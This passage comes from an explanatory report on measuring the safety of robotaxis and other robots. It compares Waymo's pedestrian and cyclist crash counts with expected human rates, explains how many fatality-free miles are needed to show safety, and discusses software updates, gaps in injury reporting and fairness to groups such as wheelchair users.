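| Expected from human drivers | 93 | 4.2 |
| Difference (95% interval) | −93% (−97% to −84%) | −76% (−97% to +69%) |
| Cyclist crashes | 9 | 3 |
| Expected from human drivers | 65 | 2.5 |
| Difference (95% interval) | −86% (−94% to −74%) | +19% (−62% to +269%) |

The intervals in the first column account for chance in Waymo's small counts but not for uncertainty in the expected numbers. The results in the second column are based on one to three crashes, too few to establish much. Both intervals in that column are consistent with no difference, although the same study found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

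The expected numbers also differ by more than the mileage explains. Waymo expects human drivers to have 0.34 injury crashes with pedestrians per million miles, about four times the rate in the IIHS study. One reason is that Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. Another is that it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense, while the IIHS study averages over whole urban areas, including Oakland and other places around San Francisco.

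Applying the IIHS study's human rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles shows how much this matters. At those rates, human drivers would have about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes. Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes are still clearly fewer, but its 9 cyclist crashes are consistent with a rate anywhere from 70% below to 25% above the human one. The comparison is biased against Waymo, because busy city streets have more pedestrians and cyclists than suburbs do. Still, it shows that the evidence for pedestrians is robust, while the evidence for cyclists relies more on Waymo's adjustments.

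The IIHS study is only partly independent. Two of its three authors had worked with Waymo staff to write a checklist for such comparisons, and the study relies on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. The researchers also had to make fine judgements about which collisions were possibly reportable. Across all companies, they classified only 6 of 39 collisions with pedestrians that way.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable driverless crashes were empty. This lowers the overall injury rate because fewer people were there to get hurt, but it can't explain a lower rate for pedestrians. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to a new city or a snowy road.

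### How many miles without a death

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that the absence of deaths proves little until a fleet has driven a very long way. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile and deaths occur independently. The probability of no deaths in n miles is then

P(0) = e^(−λn)

If the death rate λ were 3/n per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles would be about 5%. After n miles without a death, one can therefore rule out any rate above 3/n per mile with 95% confidence.

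In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to the American average at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. The requirement changes with the human rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives the rates for 2024 and 2025. NHTSA's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, gives 1.12 for the same period. The council is a nonprofit that counts deaths more broadly, including some on private property.

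| Human death rate | Per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---:|---:|
| NHTSA, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| NHTSA, 2025 | 1.10 | 273 million |
| NHTSA, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| NSC, first half of 2026 | 1.12 | 268 million |
| Pedestrians only, approximate | 0.23 | 1.3 billion |

The target rate for pedestrian deaths also changes over time. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that pedestrian deaths fell by 8% in 2025, while cyclist deaths rose by 4%. If the pedestrian death rate also fell by 8%, a fleet would need about 1.4 billion miles.

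Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the requirement for 2025, but they included a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone. If that death counts, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and matching the rate for early 2026 would take about 465 million miles. If only deaths that the robot caused count, the human rate must also exclude deaths that other drivers caused. Either way, the national average is a rough comparison, because it includes motorways and country roads.

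Testing a robot's safety takes much less driving if we count injuries instead of deaths. At Waymo's estimate of the rate for human drivers, about 9 million miles without a pedestrian injury would be enough. But inferring a low death rate from a low injury rate assumes that the robot's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than a human driver's.

By the same arithmetic, a hospital that would accept one injury per 100,000 deliveries would need 300,000 deliveries without an injury to show that its medicine robot meets that limit. At 100 deliveries a day, this would take over eight years. Twenty such hospitals could do it in five months by pooling their records. Even if none of the 4,500 deliveries in the Moscow trial hurt anyone, the trial would rule out only injury rates above 1 in 1,500.

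### When the software changes

Pooling robots' records to estimate an injury rate works only if the robots behave alike, and a fleet's behaviour can change overnight. A software release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, for example.

Waymo's total had passed 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, a release in use for two months would cover about 33 million miles. If nobody died in that time, its record would rule out only death rates above 9 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the human average.

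Pedestrian injuries are a better warning sign. Over 33 million miles, there would be about 11 pedestrian injury crashes at the human rate that Waymo uses and about one at Waymo's own past rate. The company would soon notice a software release that drove as badly as people do. It probably wouldn't notice one that doubled the risk, since two crashes instead of one could easily be chance.

A developer can partly fill this gap by running recordings of old crashes and near misses through the new software, as Uber did after the Tempe collision. This tests whether the new version handles known dangers, but it can't reveal dangers that only the new version creates. A regulator could ask for results by software version alongside the total, since good results from early versions can hide problems in a recent one.

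### Injuries without a distance

For most robots, nobody outside the company can calculate an injury rate. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads, but not their mileage. IIHS notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other companies don't. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 89 crashes that the researchers considered reportable and Zoox, another robotaxi company, had 10. Without Zoox's mileage, these counts don't show which company's cars are safer.

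Researchers without mileage data can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA. This method can reveal unusual patterns but not crash rates. For example, front-to-rear collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers. But Waymo's rate of these collisions is about half the human rate. Their share is high because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is even further below the human rate.

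The order covers motor vehicles, so it generally doesn't apply to a delivery robot built for pavements. American states and cities set their own rules for these robots. In workplaces, employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration about a worker's death within 8 hours, and about a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. If the medicine robot broke a nurse's hip and she was admitted to hospital, her employer would have to report it. This rule doesn't cover a visitor with the same injury, because the visitor isn't an employee. The reports also don't include how far the robot had driven.

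The United States therefore has no national record of both injuries and distance travelled for pavement robots, warehouse machines or humanoids. Companies sometimes announce totals, such as the 65,000 hours that Agility's earlier Digit robots had worked behind barriers. Even if nobody was hurt, that total would rule out only rates above one injury per 22,000 hours, which is about 11 years of full-time shifts.

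News reports don't provide the missing injury rate. The bus in Tallinn and the lawsuit in Tempe show how a delivery robot might hurt people, but two incidents could come from 10,000 trips or 10 million. Many minor injuries also never reach a newspaper, and dozens of newspapers may cover the same unusual injury.

A better reporting rule could simply require every operator to report injuries to anyone, along with trips, distance, place and software version. Teoh and colleagues recommend something similar for driverless cars, with mileage by month and location. They also want one clear record per crash, after finding only 977 separate incidents among 1,692 reports. A hospital with indoor robots would also need to record near misses, because one building may never have enough injuries to calculate a useful rate.

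### Who bears the risk

A fleet of robots can lower the average risk of injury while making some people less safe. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year in a city, two of whom use wheelchairs. If robots replaced those drivers and injured 50 pedestrians a year, four of them wheelchair users, the average risk would halve but the risk to wheelchair users would double.

A regulator can require the robot to meet the limit for each group g separately:

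k_g/n ≤ c · h_g

This is fairer, but for small groups it is almost impossible to check. If wheelchair users accounted for 1% of the 93 pedestrian crashes that Waymo expects human drivers to have over 271.3 million miles, that would be about one crash. A fleet exactly as dangerous to them as human drivers would have a 39% chance of having no crashes with wheelchair users over that distance.

A fleet with a low average injury rate can also cause new kinds of accident. The Cruise car hit someone and then drove on with the person underneath, which a human driver would rarely do. Such an accident may be too rare to affect the rate and still have a cause that an engineer can fix. Because a whole fleet runs the same software, one fault can appear in hundreds of cars at once, for instance during an earthquake. The formula for deaths assumes independent events, so millions of ordinary miles don't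 rule out that kind of failure.

A low injury rate shouldn't excuse a known fault. Waymo went ahead with its school-bus recall although it knew of no collisions. If a low overall injury rate had excused the fault, children getting off a bus would have had less protection because the cars were good at junctions.

### Whether better than human is enough

On roads, there is a strong case for accepting robots that are merely better than human drivers. Human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, and pedestrians didn't choose to share the street with them any more than with robots. If a robotaxi actually replaces a human driver and injures fewer people, refusing it until it is nearly perfect leaves more people hurt.

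But the average human driver is a lower standard than the careful one in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. Teoh and colleagues themselves say that a lower crash rate than that of humans doesn't make a deployment "safe". A machine that avoids all the crashes drunk drivers cause could have an excellent record and still hit a child whom a careful driver would have avoided.

The argument from replacement also depends on what the robot replaces. If the medicine robot takes over from porters who push heavy trolleys and sometimes run into people, the porters' injury rate is a sensible upper limit for the robot's. If it replaces a pneumatic tube, which can't knock anyone over, the corridor becomes more dangerous even if the robot is ten times safer than a porter. The same is true if deliveries become so cheap that the hospital starts sending single items on demand. Bystanders then bear a new risk,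 mostly to save someone else time.

The hospital could set c well below 1 to allow for this, but it would then need even more deliveries to show that the robot met the limit. It would probably never have enough deliveries to show this for patients on crutches or in wheelchairs. It would have to protect them with requirements it can test before anyone gets hurt, such as a lower speed, more room to pass, and waiting places away from ramps and lift doors.
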